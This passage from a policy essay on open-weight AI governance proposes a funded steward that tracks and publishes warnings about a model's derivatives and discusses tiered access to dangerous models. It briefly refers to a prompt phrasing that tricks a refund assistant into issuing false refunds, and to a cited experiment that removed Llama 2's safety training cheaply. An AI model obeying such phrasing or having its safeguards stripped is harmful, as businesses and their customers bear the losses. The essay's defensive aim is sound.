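A common objection to giving modifiers any duty is that volunteers would stop sharing their work. This is a good argument against requiring hobbyists to run expensive tests or guarantee that a model is safe, but a much weaker one against asking which model they started from and what data they added, because they already know the answers. Chae and colleagues similarly distinguish disclosing information, which they consider a minimal burden, from restricting what people may do. Buytaert raises a related worry that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy would protect them from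 competition.

Dividing duties by control does not ensure that a warning reaches the people who can act on it. Partnership on AI says all parties should share information about problems they find. If nobody coordinates this, each party may assume that another has already sent the warning.

### A steward for the model

Open-source projects often solve this coordination problem by giving somebody the job, as Drupal does with its security team. A popular open-weight model could have a similar steward, with paid staff who keep its documentation current after the original developer has stopped maintaining the model.

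When a researcher reported the refund phrasing, the steward would confirm that it worked, test some widely used derivatives and add a dated warning to the model card. It would ask the platform to show the warning on the pages of declared derivatives. It would also send the warning directly to subscribers, with advice such as requiring an employee to approve each refund. The steward could do all this without controlling anyone's copy of the model.

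A steward that takes over the model card would need the developer's help, because the weights do not show how the developer filtered the training data or tested earlier versions. The developer could provide its test sets, unpublished results and a technical contact when it releases the model. Partnership on AI already recommends that developers set criteria for ending support for a model, and the same policy could include a plan for passing the card to a steward.

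Paying for this would be the hardest part. To use invented figures, if a small team and its computing cost $500,000 a year and 250 companies split the bill equally, each would pay $2,000, much less than it would cost to test the model alone. But a company could pay nothing and still read the public warnings. Before the Heartbleed bug was discovered, large companies similarly relied on OpenSSL while paying little or nothing towards its upkeep.

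The steward could keep its warnings free and fund its work by selling private testing of customers' own derivative models, much as OpenSSL sells support contracts. Selling the warnings would raise more money, but the refund company would not receive them unless it subscribed. The developer could instead set aside money at release. That would be more reliable than donations, though the steward might hesitate to publish bad news about its only funder. Contributions from several developers and product makers would reduce this risk.

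A steward makes the most sense for a model with thousands of derivatives. The steward could not investigate every hobbyist's upload, and it would reach the refund company only if the company knew which model it was using. EU law would not guarantee that the steward did good work either, because the rules for open-source stewards concern cybersecurity and carry no fines.

### Restricting access to the most dangerous models

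Even a well-funded steward can only describe a danger and advise people how to avoid it, which does little to stop someone who wants to cause harm. Some researchers therefore want access to depend on how dangerous a model is.

Özcan and colleagues propose making openness proportional to demonstrated safety. Most models could remain freely downloadable. For the most capable ones, developers could give the weights only to approved researchers, as UK Biobank does with medical data, or let people experiment with the models in a controlled environment without obtaining the weights. They accept that future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

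In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain propose a stricter version with three tiers of systems, for learning, exploration and frontier work. Learning systems could have open weights and anonymous users, while the public could not download frontier systems. Independent bodies would assess each system's capability, autonomy, field of use and safety record, and set its tier by whichever was most worrying.

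They mainly argue that testing the original model reveals little about its derivatives. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. An accurate model card for the original would not make the altered copy less dangerous.

Restricted access would also let the developer know whom to warn, because it would have a list of everyone with the weights. But the list would stay complete only if recipients could not pass the model on. The hobbyist could not publish a fine-tuned copy, and the refund company would lose the cheap model it wanted.

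Weights are also difficult to assign to a tier before anyone has built a product with them. On Toh and Jain's scale, high autonomy includes operating for long periods with authority over outside actions. An assistant that issues refunds all day without approval arguably fits this description, which would push it towards the frontier tier. The same model would be in a lower tier if an employee approved each refund. The company using the model decides whether to require that approval, long after the developer has released the weights.

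Buytaert would let governments block a release only on clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier to cause and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. A block might achieve little if a similar model is available from another country. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open model met the first condition, though he expected that one eventually would. Waiting for clear evidence is risky because a developer cannot undo a release if the evidence arrives late.

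Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because its developer cannot monitor users or withdraw access. They also take into account how well society can defend itself. A model that is highly capable in biology might be too risky to release now but acceptable once companies that make custom DNA screen their orders.

Tiered access would still depend on documentation, because the people assigning tiers would need test results. Toh and Jain would give the narrowest access to a system whose developer has not demonstrated its safety, or provisionally move it up a tier. A developer that wanted a wide release would therefore have a strong reason to run a worst-case test and publish the result, which few do now. It would also have a stronger reason to exaggerate the system's safety, so outside evaluators would have to repeat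 some of the tests.

The effect on the refund company would depend largely on which models regulators restricted. Özcan and colleagues would probably leave its model open, since a phrasing that produces false refunds is far less serious than the catastrophic misuse they want to prevent. The company would then still need someone to tell it about that phrasing.
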